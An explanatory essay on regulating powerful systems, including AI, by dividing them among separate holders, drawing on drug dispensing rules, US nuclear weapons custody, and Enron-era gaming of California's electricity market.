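# Splitting powerful AI systems into separately controlled parts as a way to regulate them

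## Why a regulator would divide a system into parts

A legislature or regulator can regulate a powerful system by splitting it into parts, putting different parties in control of them, and setting rules for what may pass between them. This is meant to prevent any one party from using the whole system alone and to make each part small enough to inspect. Governments have divided banks, electricity companies and the supply of medicines in this way. Several proposals would do the same to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few firms hold systems that outsiders find hard to examine as a whole.

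Prescription medicines are a familiar example of a divided system. In many countries, a doctor may prescribe a drug but not sell it, and a pharmacist may sell it only with a prescription. Prescribing and dispensing are modules, which are parts of a larger system that each do a bounded job and that someone can examine or replace separately from the rest. The interface is the point where modules meet and what may pass there, in this case a signed form naming a drug and a dose. A law on what the form must contain and who may sign it is an interface rule. The modules are under separate control because different people hold them and neither person can supply the drug alone.

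The rule separating prescribing from dispensing exists largely because a doctor who earns money from each drug has a motive to prescribe more. *Challenges of medicines management in the public and private sector*, a study of Ghana's health insurance scheme, cites figures showing that in Zimbabwe, prescriptions from doctors who also dispense contain about twice as many medicines as those from doctors who do not. In Malaysia, the ratio is seven to one. The two groups of doctors may see different patients, so the figures do not measure the effect of the rule exactly.

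Separating prescribing from dispensing worked less well in Taiwan. Physicians resisted it, and in 1997 the government settled on a "dual track" that let pharmacists work either in independent pharmacies or in doctors' clinics. *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found from government data that 6,020 of 11,546 clinics, or 52.1%, employed their own pharmacists in 2016. Other doctors opened a pharmacy next door and hired a pharmacist to run it, as the law required. Anyone could own a pharmacy, so the doctor collected both the fee for releasing the prescription and the fee for filling it. About a third of Taiwan's pharmacies were of this kind in 2006.

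Gaming is conduct like this, which meets the wording of an interface rule but defeats its purpose. Here it led to recombination, in which separated modules, or substitutes for them, come back under one party's control. The pharmacist still looked at each prescription, which had some value, but was now paid by the doctor who wrote it.

### Parts, owners and overseers

The clinics still divided the work but no longer divided ownership. People often confuse these two kinds of division with each other and with a third arrangement, in which several overseers monitor an undivided system.

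Nearly every large firm builds its products from modules so that teams can work without waiting for each other and faulty parts are easy to replace. But the firm still owns every part and can rejoin, rewrite or bypass them as it likes. Separate ownership removes that freedom. Its strictest form is structural separation, a legal ban on one firm owning or running two specified stages of an industry.

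Adding overseers does neither of these things. If a health ministry, an insurer and a medical board all audited a doctor who sells what he prescribes, the doctor would face more scrutiny but would still act alone. Each auditor would have to understand the whole practice, and most of the auditing would happen after the patient had taken the drug.

Separate ownership therefore gives somebody the power to refuse, which the other two arrangements do not. It does not make the parts easy to understand. If two owners hold halves of a badly divided system, they must exchange so much that no rule can cover it all.

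### Where a cut is clean

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of which systems can easily be divided into parts. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of administration, called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r<sub>ij</sub> be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. In a square table of these rates, ordered room by room, the large ones all fall in blocks along the diagonal, and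 everything outside the blocks is smaller than some small quantity ε.

In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. The cubicles in a room, for example, settle at a common temperature within hours, regardless of what happens in the other rooms. In the long run, over days, each part depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. Once the rooms have settled, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe the whole building. An inspector can therefore study one room as though the others did not exist, and afterwards needs only a single figure from each of them.

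Simon also calculated how much work this saves, using an example about problem solving rather than inspection. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who must get all ten right at once faces 100<sup>10</sup> combinations and will try about fifty billion billion of them on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, he needs only about 500 trials. Checking a system part by part reduces the work in the same way, provided that each part gives its own sign when it is right. But the clicks are a defect in a safe, and whatever makes a system easy to check one part at a time can also make it easy to attack that way.

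Simon called near-decomposability "a rather strong property" and said that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have it, although it is common in nature and in organisations. Even his economic example needed an exception, because household consumption has strong links to most other sectors. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on how his views developed, adds that non-linear causes are a problem for the idea, because where a small change can have a large effect, a weak link is no longer safe. A regulator cannot make ε small by decree, so it must either divide the system where the links are already weak or take on the work of weakening them.

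Software designers choose where to divide a program, and ten years after Simon, the computer scientist David Parnas asked how to choose well. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. The conventional design has a module for each step: reading in, shifting, sorting and printing. These modules all share one format for storing the text, so a programmer who changes the format has to change every module. In the other design, each module contains one design decision, such as how to store the lines, and the rest of the program can use that module only through a standard interface. A programmer can then change the format by changing only one module.

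Parnas called this criterion information hiding. It helps an inspector because a module that does not rely on the internal details of its neighbours can be understood by itself. In Parnas's subjective judgment, which he did not test on readers, nobody can understand the printing module in the conventional design without knowing something about the three modules before it. The obvious way to divide an industry by law is also step by step, and his example is a reason to be wary of it.

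Two of Parnas's remarks raise problems for a regulator. He held that a good interface reveals as little as possible about the inside of a module, so an overseer who can watch only the interface will learn little, and inspecting the module requires a right to look inside it. He also observed that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. He treated a module as a "responsibility assignment", a division of the work among people, so the boundary between modules may not exist in the code that runs.

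### Counting the links

Even when modules are cleanly separated, an overseer has to monitor the connections between them, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of modules. A system of n modules has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten modules allow 45 connections, twenty allow 190, and a hundred allow 4,950. If the rules differ by direction, so that A may send B something that B may not send A, the overseer has to write twice as many rules.

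The usual way to reduce the number of links between modules is to route all communication through a hub. With ten modules, this leaves ten links to watch instead of 45, and an inspector at the hub can see all the permitted traffic. But whoever runs the hub can also read, delay or refuse any message, and if the hub breaks down, all ten modules stop. The hub's operator is often also the integrator, the party that joins the modules into a working system, so dividing a system among ten holders can give an eleventh party control of all of it.

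### What division promises

Supporters of division claim that it gives inspectors smaller parts to examine, gives each holder of a part a veto, and makes traffic between parts visible at the boundary. All of this is familiar in computer security, where Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles in 1975. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the list in the lecture slides *Principles*.

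Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protective mechanisms to be small enough for somebody to read the design line by line, because ordinary users never try forbidden paths and so would not discover a mistake that opens one. Their version of the veto is a lock with two keys, like that of a bank's safe-deposit box. Once different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the box, although two holders who collude can still open it and either can block a legitimate use. Their rule for traffic was that the system must check every access to every object, which requires a foolproof way of identifying who is asking. They also advised suspicion of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

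Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that, of these principles, separation of privilege (the two-key principle) had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and checking every access had "failed to thrive". This judgment is discouraging, although it concerns computer security rather than regulation. Engineers can install a second key once, but they have to defend simplicity and complete checking again with every new feature.

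### What can undo it

Gaming and recombination have already occurred in Taiwan's clinics. Recombination can also happen openly, through a change in the law. The United States separated commercial and investment banking in the early 1930s, then allowed one firm to do both again in 1999. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) says the original split gave the financial system a degree of modularity, and argues that short-term and risky business prevailed inside the merged firms after the split ended. He connects this with the 2008 financial crisis, though he grants that the cause of the crisis is still disputed.

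Division can also fail even when every holder is honest and no rule is broken. The joined system may show emergent behaviour, which nobody can find by examining any module alone. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can happen when components that have not failed interact unsafely. An inspector can therefore judge every component correctly and still miss the danger. Engineers have formal methods for reasoning from parts to wholes, but these depend on correct assumptions about how the parts interact.

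Perrow, an American sociologist, also gave the classic reason to doubt that parts will stay separate in operation. He called a system tightly coupled when its processes allow no delay, run in a fixed order, offer only one way to reach the goal, and leave little slack in supplies or staff. In such a system, a failure in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. He distinguished tight coupling from complexity, the scope for unexpected interactions. The dangerous systems have both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term.

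The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the operators would have easily handled any one of the four on its own. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

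Separate control faces a dilemma that Perrow found in organisations running complex, tightly coupled systems. Tight coupling calls for central command, because there is no time to confer and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the people close to a part also need authority, because in a complex system only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow knew of no clear solution short of massive redesign. Separate control is hard for a regulator because a veto takes time to use. If the process does not pause at the boundary between parts, whoever controls a part can object only afterwards.

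Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (adding backup devices). Backups do add complexity, but designers can also loosen the coupling between parts. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, strictly limited the handover of aircraft from one sector to the next, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Perrow also recommended decoupling, and in his 2012 essay he praised modular designs because failures do not cascade through them and engineers can test the modules independently.

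The remaining difference between them is mostly about cost. Perrow notes that Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly safer and more tolerant of errors than American ones, but far less efficient, and he thinks competition pushes operators to run risky systems faster and hotter. Operators will probably give up this kind of slack unless a rule requires them to keep it.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned in training, called parameters or weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A language model uses its parameters to estimate how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. It then picks a fragment, adds it and repeats the process. Large language models usually have billions of parameters or more, according to Chen, Gong and colleagues in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*. Training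 compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to set the parameters. For the largest models, this takes great numbers of specialised chips. An AI agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser, and can take a series of actions towards a goal.

Some AI systems have parts that are easy to identify. Models that handle both pictures and text typically consist of a language model, an encoder that extracts features from the image, and an adapter between the two. The researcher Eric Drexler has similarly proposed building advanced AI out of bounded services. Separate parts are much harder to find inside a language model, because training adjusts the parameters together and engineers don't assign a function to each group of them. Parts with separate owners can also remain tightly coupled. Many products depend on the same few models, and Chen, Gong and their co-authors warn in their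 survey that a failure at one organisation can spread down the supply chain to the rest.

Whether division works is therefore a matter of particulars, and four questions bring them out in any case, from an electricity market to a group of AI agents:

- Who holds each part?
- What may pass between the parts, and who can see it?
- What can an overseer check part by part?
- How did the arrangement fail, how did people game it, or how did it come undone?

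For an arrangement that exists only as a proposal, the last question becomes how it could fail.

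## Nuclear weapons: cores and casings in separate hands

For part of the 1950s, the United States kept some of its nuclear weapons in two pieces. A civilian commission held the removable cores of nuclear material, and the armed forces held the rest. The bombs did not work without their cores, and inserting them required the President's approval.

An earlier plan would have divided the whole nuclear industry along similar lines. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his undersecretary, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants. The State Department published their plan that March in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

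The consultants sorted nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's nuclear materials and carry out all the dangerous work. Nations and private firms could do the safe work under licence, and whether work was safe depended on the plant, the materials and how easily an inspector could check them. The plan would also have simplified inspection, because nations could not run dangerous plants, so an inspector who found a nation running one would not have to work out what it intended.

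The consultants did not want to give the authority a total monopoly because they thought it would disrupt so many industrial practices that nations might never accept it. They left most research in national and private hands as "non-dangerous", but outsiders could not easily judge which work was dangerous. One way to make material safer was to denature it, or alter it so that it was hard to use in a bomb. The State Department later published further comments because the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing gave, and secrecy had kept the technical facts out of the original report.

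The plan failed because it needed a holder that two rivals would both trust. According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Byrnes himself was among those who distrusted the Soviet Union and thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage. President Truman still made the plan official policy, and the United States took a version of it to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union would have had to accept outside control while the United States still had bombs, and it refused.

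### The commission's custody

In the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, Congress made a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the military, responsible for developing, making and keeping nuclear weapons. The President could direct the commission to deliver weapons or nuclear material to the armed forces when he thought national defence required it. The fullest official account of what followed is the once-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

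At first, the commission held entire weapons, casings as well as cores, and lent them to the military only for short training periods. Military leaders objected from the start. In 1948, they argued that fighting forces need a single chain of command, and that if two organizations control one function, somebody may be too confused to act. They also doubted that crews could rely on a weapon they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that skilled civilians would find ways to improve them while maintaining them.

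Truman sided with the commission in July 1948, a month after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began. He had already ordered bombers to England and West Germany, so the aircraft were now across the Atlantic from their weapons.

Bradbury's argument weakened as the military learned to do the work. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had eleven employees and the armed forces had about 500 people, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. The commission did not have enough staff to do this itself. By 1951, at least one commissioner thought the commission's custody was "an empty concept". The commission could still keep the weapons until the President ordered otherwise, but it relied on the military to tell it what condition they were in.

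### How the military gained custody

The division between cores and casings began in 1950 as a concession to the military. As the Korean War raised fears for Europe, Truman let the armed forces store the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The cores stayed in the United States under the commission's control, and aircraft would fly them out if the President approved. This shortened the time to a first strike and required fewer transport aircraft, which were scarce.

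The complete separation of cores from military custody lasted only about a year. In April 1951, Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a small number of nuclear components. Under the Act, only the President could refuse a transfer, though the commission could argue against it. Dean had expected to give President Truman his views on any such request, but when he telephoned the White House, Truman had already decided to approve it. The weapons reached an Air Force unit on Guam in late June.

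Later rules expanded military custody. In September 1952, Truman approved the principle that the Defense Department should have custody of all nuclear weapons overseas, and of as many at home as readiness required. In June 1953, President Eisenhower let the department send cores to ships and to bases where the United States needed no other government's consent, as long as no location received more cores than it had casings.

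Eisenhower made an exception in 1955 for weapons with an explosive force above 600 kilotons. These remained in the commission's custody even at military bases, and nobody could put a core into one unless a commission custodian approved and was present. The custodians depended largely on the military's communications networks to reach their own headquarters. Base personnel could receive other components containing nuclear material for maintenance and exercises, and the two agencies agreed that this would not count as a transfer of custody.

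The Joint Chiefs complained that these arrangements slowed units down, and a practice alert in June 1955 had already exposed serious delays in transferring weapons. In April 1956, Eisenhower approved a procedure under which all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically once certain commanders declared a defence emergency, without anyone having to ask the President for the transfer. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson argued that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, could reveal what the ship was carrying. The commission agreed to withdraw its civilians from ships, aircraft and vehicles, and from February 1957 military officers acted as its custodians wherever the high-yield weapons were dispersed.

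The commission kept its legal title, and the officers had orders to protect it. But the officers worked for the party they were supposed to check, as the pharmacists in Taiwan's clinics did.

In February 1959, Eisenhower transferred all dispersed weapons to the Defense Department, leaving the commission with a reserve at storage sites. Custody by a small civilian staff had been more plausible when the arsenal was small. The stockpile had grown from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 by the time of the transfer, according to the official history.

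The commission used its diminished position once more in February 1961, when its acting chairman told the new president, Kennedy, that it would delay carrying out Eisenhower's last dispersal order so that Kennedy could review it. The commission was concerned about sending weapons abroad and losing civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested, and in May Kennedy let the transfers go ahead for American forces but not for allied ones. The military received the remaining reserve in 1966–67, a period the official history calls "Final Custody".

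### Built-in cores and allied aircraft

The weapons had also changed. By the mid-1950s, the Joint Chiefs' rules covered weapons whose nuclear component was an integral part, and the 1959 dispersal plan included sealed weapons for air defence and anti-submarine warfare. A commission custodian could not keep the core of such a weapon and give the rest to a bomber crew, so he had to either keep the whole weapon or hand it over.

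The same problem arose in Europe, where the United States offered from 1957 to station nuclear weapons for its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) to use in a war. American law barred foreign governments from possessing them. The Defense Department answered that the weapons would remain in American "custody", a word that did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. NATO's military headquarters defined it as enough control that no one could obtain a weapon, or information about it, without proper authorisation except by force.

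American custodians could hold back a vital part of some weapons that didn't need to be ready quickly until permission to fire arrived. Other weapons had to be ready too quickly for this. In 1960, NATO's commander authorised some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft ready to leave within fifteen minutes, under arrangements that included complete American weapons aboard allied planes. Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American officer and the other by an allied officer.

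Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected that defence officials had promised in 1958 to keep nuclear components apart from aircraft and missiles. A subcommittee that toured Europe in late 1960 concluded that the State and Defense Departments had not complied with the intent of the Act. If the committee was right, the departments had gamed a ban on foreign possession by substituting a looser term. The departments maintained that an American who controlled the final step still possessed the weapon. Even the committee's leading members disagreed about where possession ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought attaching the weapon to an allied aircraft created joint possession, while Representative Chet Holifield thought control lapsed only when the aircraft took off.

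### From possession to permission

The subcommittee recommended permissive action links, and Kennedy adopted the recommendation. These are locks that stop a weapon from working until somebody enters the correct code. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, officials wanted the locks to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon or a disturbed individual from trying to fire one. Kennedy had stopped sending further weapons for allied forces until there were plans to install the locks.

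On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy committed the government to buying suitable locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A memorandum of March 1963 gave the work the highest national priority, according to *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, an entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb. The 1962 order did not cover every American weapon. In August 1963, the Defense Department put off deciding on locks for its Minuteman missiles until a feasibility study was ready, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman*.

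The locks resolved a conflict between readiness and separation that had existed since custody was first divided. Every handover between the commission and the military took time, and commanders could cite an alert that had gone badly or an aircraft that had to return to base for its core. The benefit of separation was harder to demonstrate because it consisted of incidents that didn't happen. With a lock, the complete weapon could be kept beside its aircraft, but the crew couldn't use it until they received a code. This kept a pause in a process that had become what Perrow would call tightly coupled.

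But a lock divides power differently from a custodian. The commission's custodian originally came from a separate civilian agency, had the right to be present and could count what was there. A code can stay within the military chain of command that holds the weapon. It then restrains the local crew but gives no outside body a veto or a way to see the weapon. Permission can also be given in advance, as it was in 1956 when Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. An overseer therefore has to know who can issue the code and under what standing orders, as well as where the weapons are.

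### India's separate storage

India has long seemed to show that a nuclear state can keep its warheads and launchers apart. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. Analysts have generally assumed that it stores them away from their launchers in peacetime. This suits its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, since a country that intends only to retaliate can take some time to assemble its weapons, provided enough of them survive the first attack.

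Kristensen and Korda now think India may have begun to put a small number of warheads on a single submarine during occasional patrols. Gulf News' *Watchdog links deployed warheads to India's growing submarine deterrent force* (2026) reports that SIPRI estimates the number at 12 and had never before assessed India as having any warheads operationally deployed.

The likely cause is a change in the launchers. India's World points out that a submarine could not guarantee retaliation if it had to surface in a crisis to assemble its weapons. India is also putting land-based missiles in sealed canisters. Official video of a January 2015 test showed that the seal stayed unbroken until launch, which leaves little opportunity to fit a warhead at the last moment.

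None of this proves that the warheads are aboard. SIPRI infers it from patrols and canisters, and says only that India "may" now occasionally deploy them. The Wire's headline, *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* (2026), omitted the "may". CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, complains that press reports confuse the normal operation of such vessels with weapons ready for immediate use. StratNews Global (2026) reported that Zahir Kazmi, a Pakistani arms control adviser, claimed the finding vindicated him, but he works for the body that manages a rival arsenal. Outsiders had also only assumed the earlier separation, so they have no inspected baseline for measuring a change.

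China may be moving the same way. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has deployed up to 34 of its roughly 620 warheads, although it still stores the vast majority separately.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The pressure for readiness could easily recur with AI. A company that must wait for a second holder's consent each time it uses a model will object much as the Joint Chiefs did, and may redesign its system to avoid the wait.

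A nuclear core, however, is a single object that guards can lock away and inspectors can count, and if someone steals it, it is missing. Transfers of nuclear weapons can also be reversed, as when the military returned obsolete weapons to the commission in the 1961 fiscal year. An AI model's parameters are held in a file that somebody can copy while leaving the original in place, so a custodian who accounts for every authorised copy may still not know whether there are others. A government that has let the file out also cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

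Coded locks alone do not keep control of an AI model divided. They work on weapons because a crew cannot make a second, unlocked bomb from the one in its care. But anyone with a complete, readable copy of a model's parameters can run the model with other software that requires no code. Reproducing the control that the Atomic Energy Commission had in 1950 would require that no single holder ever have the complete file in usable form. Proposals to share control of a model through cryptography or special hardware aim to achieve this.

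## California's electricity market: trading against the rules between the parts

In 1996, California split its electricity industry into separate parts. The custodians of nuclear cores guarded objects that rarely moved, but these parts had to exchange schedules and money every hour. Traders soon learned to profit from the rules for those exchanges.

Before the reform, a single utility generated, carried and delivered each customer's electricity and sent the bill, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The Electric Utility Industry Restructuring Act of September 1996 opened generation to competition. The California Legislature foresaw part of the danger, and in *§ 330* of the Public Utilities Code it declared a need to stop any participant from using market power, the ability to move prices in one's own favour, to distort the new institutions.

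### Who held what

Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, described the new arrangement in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003). The state's three large private utilities sold their oil- and gas-fired power stations to companies that had no duty to serve any particular customer. The utilities still served households and businesses, but they had to sell all the power they generated to a new Power Exchange and buy all the power they needed from it. The Exchange held an auction for each hour of the following day.

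A second new body, the Independent System Operator (ISO), ran the grid. The utilities still owned their transmission lines, but the ISO operated them (Los Angeles Times, 1996). The ISO also ran a small real-time market to correct last-minute differences between supply and demand.

Several bodies shared the oversight. FERC approved the rules of both markets and allowed sellers to charge market prices. The state's Public Utilities Commission supervised the utilities' purchasing. A politically appointed Oversight Board had authority over the ISO, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Some cities, including Los Angeles, owned utilities and transmission lines that the ISO did not run, and city utilities were largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

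The parts communicated mostly through schedules, which stated who would generate power and who would consume it. By 10 a.m., the Exchange and every other firm authorised to submit schedules had to send the ISO a balanced schedule for the next day, meaning one in which generation equalled consumption (called load). If the schedules together would put more power on a line than it could carry, the line counted as congested, and the ISO used bids from buyers and sellers to decide who would change plans and at what price. It charged firms whose schedules added to the congestion and paid firms whose schedules sent power in the opposite direction on that line.

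But a firm could depart from its schedule by buying or selling the difference at the real-time price, and during the market's first years it paid no further penalty.

### One commodity, several prices

The same megawatt-hour (one megawatt of power for an hour) could sell under quite different rules, depending on which boundary it crossed and when.

| Where a firm sold | Limit on the price | How the seller was paid |
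|---|---|---|
| Power Exchange, a day ahead | In practice, the cap in the later real-time market, since buyers could wait | One clearing price for each hour, by zone if lines were congested |
| ISO real-time market | $750 per megawatt-hour in May 2000, $250 by August | One clearing price |
| ISO emergency purchases | None | The seller's own asking price |
| Markets outside California | None | Whatever the parties agreed |

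The utilities were the first to exploit the differences. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest buyer in the north, understated its needs at the Exchange to push the price down, and relied on the capped real-time market for the rest. For one hour in August 2000, it expected to need 9,060 megawatts (MW). It offered to buy all of that at $75 or less, but only half at $200. The price was $249.39, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW and left more than 5,200 MW for the ISO to find at the last minute. The ISO had designed its real-time market to supply less than 5% of the state's electricity.

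Traders responded with a scheme they called Fat Boy. A firm with more generation than customers invented load to balance its schedule, then collected the real-time price for the surplus. The ISO knew about this and helped. One generator, Reliant, told FERC's staff that the ISO had created an artificial point of consumption for it so that its schedules would balance. The ISO's analysts thought the scheme was benign or even useful, because it reduced the shortage the utilities had left. FERC's staff objected that an operator should get a bad rule changed rather than help firms evade it. By then, the ISO knew that parts of the schedules were false and ignored them when it planned each day's operations.

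In another scheme, Ricochet, a firm bought power at the Exchange, exported it to a partner and sold it back to the ISO at the last minute. If the ISO was short of power, it bought outside its own market, where no price cap applied. It could refuse a high price only by risking a blackout. Ten firms may have made close to $10 million this way in the first week of December 2000.

Traders should have closed the price gap between the markets by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the more expensive one. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, in *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, found that the Exchange and ISO prices appeared to be converging by early 2000 but diverged sharply from May. They concluded that the rules and conditions were changing too fast for traders to exploit the gap, and that one buyer's attempt to force prices down had made this harder.

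### Paid for relief on paper

Enron, the Houston energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001, gave its schemes these names. Its lawyers had described the schemes in memos that Enron's board released to FERC in May 2002. Death Star is the clearest case of gaming an interface rule, and an example with invented numbers shows how it worked.

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW from north to south. A large buyer has understated demand in the north by 200 MW, so the schedules show power going south that northern customers will use. The schedules add up to 1,100 MW, although only 900 MW will flow. The ISO finds an overload of 100 MW, so it charges firms $20 per MW for the hour to send power south and pays the same rate to any firm sending power north.

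A trader now submits a schedule that brings 50 MW into the ISO's grid in the south and takes it out in the north. Separately, the trader books 50 MW back from north to south on a city utility's line, at $4 per MW. The two transfers form a loop, so no generator has to run and no customer receives any power. The ISO pays the trader 50 × $20 = $1,000 for the hour. The trader pays the city 50 × $4 = $200 and keeps $800. The same 900 MW would have flowed south if the trader had done nothing.

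Neither market operator could have recognised the loop from its own records. The Exchange recorded bids to buy and sell energy, and the loop had no energy to sell, so it need not have appeared there. The ISO recorded the northbound half, in which 50 MW came in and 50 MW went out, as the balance rule required. The southbound half was in the city's books. Only someone who compared the ISO's schedules with the city's bookings could see that the halves cancelled. Meters would not have helped much, because they measure the total flow on a line, not each trader's share.

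One of the lawyers wrote that Enron collected the payment "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion" (*Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*, Lawrence Journal-World).

In May 1999, Enron used the Exchange to schedule 2,900 MW across a link to Nevada that had only 15 MW of available capacity. With all the evidence in one place, the Exchange investigated, and Enron paid a settlement. Later versions of the scheme used partners and outside lines, which FERC's staff concluded were there to hide the transactions. In a document about an arrangement with PNM, a New Mexico utility, Enron wrote that "the ISO will not even be aware that PNM is in the path".

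A related scheme, Load Shift, was meant to create the congestion itself. Enron had paid $3.6 million for rights to 1,000 MW on a main north–south path, which earned money whenever the path was congested. It then overstated its load in the south and understated it in the north. The rights brought in about $33 million in July and August 2000, but FERC's staff found that the false schedules mostly hadn't affected the price, because PG&E and Southern California Edison usually set it. The ISO had traced the congestion to the way utilities scheduled their load, so Enron profited mainly from the utilities' scheduling. According to the Electricity Forum, Enron's lawyers estimated the scheme's profit at about $30 million in their first memos, but that figure was called "vastly overstated" in a later one.

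### What the investigators concluded

FERC's staff published their final report in March 2003, after a 13-month investigation. They found significant manipulation but named a shortage of supply and a "fatally flawed market design" as the root causes of the crisis. In their view, the market had worked well for its first two years and saved customers billions of dollars. They found no evidence that the schemes in the memos had contributed to California's blackouts.

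Both markets' rules had banned gaming since 1998. The ban defined gaming as "taking unfair advantage of the rules and procedures", or of congested lines, in ways that harmed consumers and the market's efficiency. It did not list particular schemes, but FERC's staff thought it had still given traders fair warning. They recommended that FERC order more than thirty firms to explain themselves and give up unjust profits. These were the staff's views rather than the commissioners', but FERC announced further enforcement the same day. Two Enron traders had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

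Some firms relied on the exact wording of the investigators' questions, as they had with the market's rules. Sempra, an energy company, denied using one scheme because the question referred to the real-time market and the trades had taken place in the hour-ahead market. The staff remarked that, on Sempra's reading, Enron had not used its own strategies either.

### How much of the bill was market power

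*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) examines why electricity had become so expensive. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, it compares the actual price with an estimate of the price in a competitive market, where every firm in the state would have run a plant whenever the price covered the cost of running it.

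They calculated each gas-fired plant's running cost from fuel prices, the plant's efficiency, its maintenance costs and, in the Los Angeles area, the price of pollution permits. They took nuclear and hydroelectric output as it had actually been, and used traders' own bids to estimate how imports would respond to a different price. Because plants break down at random, they repeated each hour's calculation 100 times with different breakdowns and averaged the results. The excess payment in an hour was then

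(P − C) × Q,

where P is the Exchange's price, C the estimated competitive price and Q the electricity sold at market prices. In August 2000, for example, P averaged $166.24 and C $76.19.

They divided the bill for each summer (June to October) into three parts. The first is what production would cost in a competitive market. The second, competitive rents, is what cheaper plants earn when a more expensive plant sets the price, which happens even if nobody has market power. The third is everything paid above the competitive price.

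| | Summer 1999 | Summer 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $0.95 billion | $2.43 billion | 21% |
| Competitive rents | $0.71 billion | $2.10 billion | 20% |
| Market power | $0.38 billion | $4.45 billion | 59% |
| Total | $2.04 billion | $8.98 billion | 100% |

The market-power figure is a remainder, so it also includes the effects of bad judgment, confusion and faults in the market's design. But several of the researchers' assumptions would tend to understate it. They found almost no excess from December to April, when demand was low and water plentiful. If they had left out some large cost of running a plant, an excess should have appeared in those months too. All three researchers had held posts on bodies that governed or monitored the markets, so they knew the system well but were not complete outsiders.

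### Gaming and the other causes

A generator can exercise this kind of market power without submitting a false schedule. When demand comes close to capacity, a large generator knows that the ISO will need its plants whatever its rivals do, so it can bid a higher price. FERC's staff also treated inflated bids and withheld plants as violations of the anti-gaming rule, which was worded broadly enough to cover them. But a high bid exploits scarcity and would be profitable even in a market with no internal boundaries, whereas Death Star was profitable only because two sets of records stopped at the same boundary.

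The sums investigators could tie to particular schemes were mostly in the tens of millions of dollars, while market power accounted for billions in a single summer. Nobody has a reliable total for the schemes, because the staff found no way to match every transaction to a strategy.

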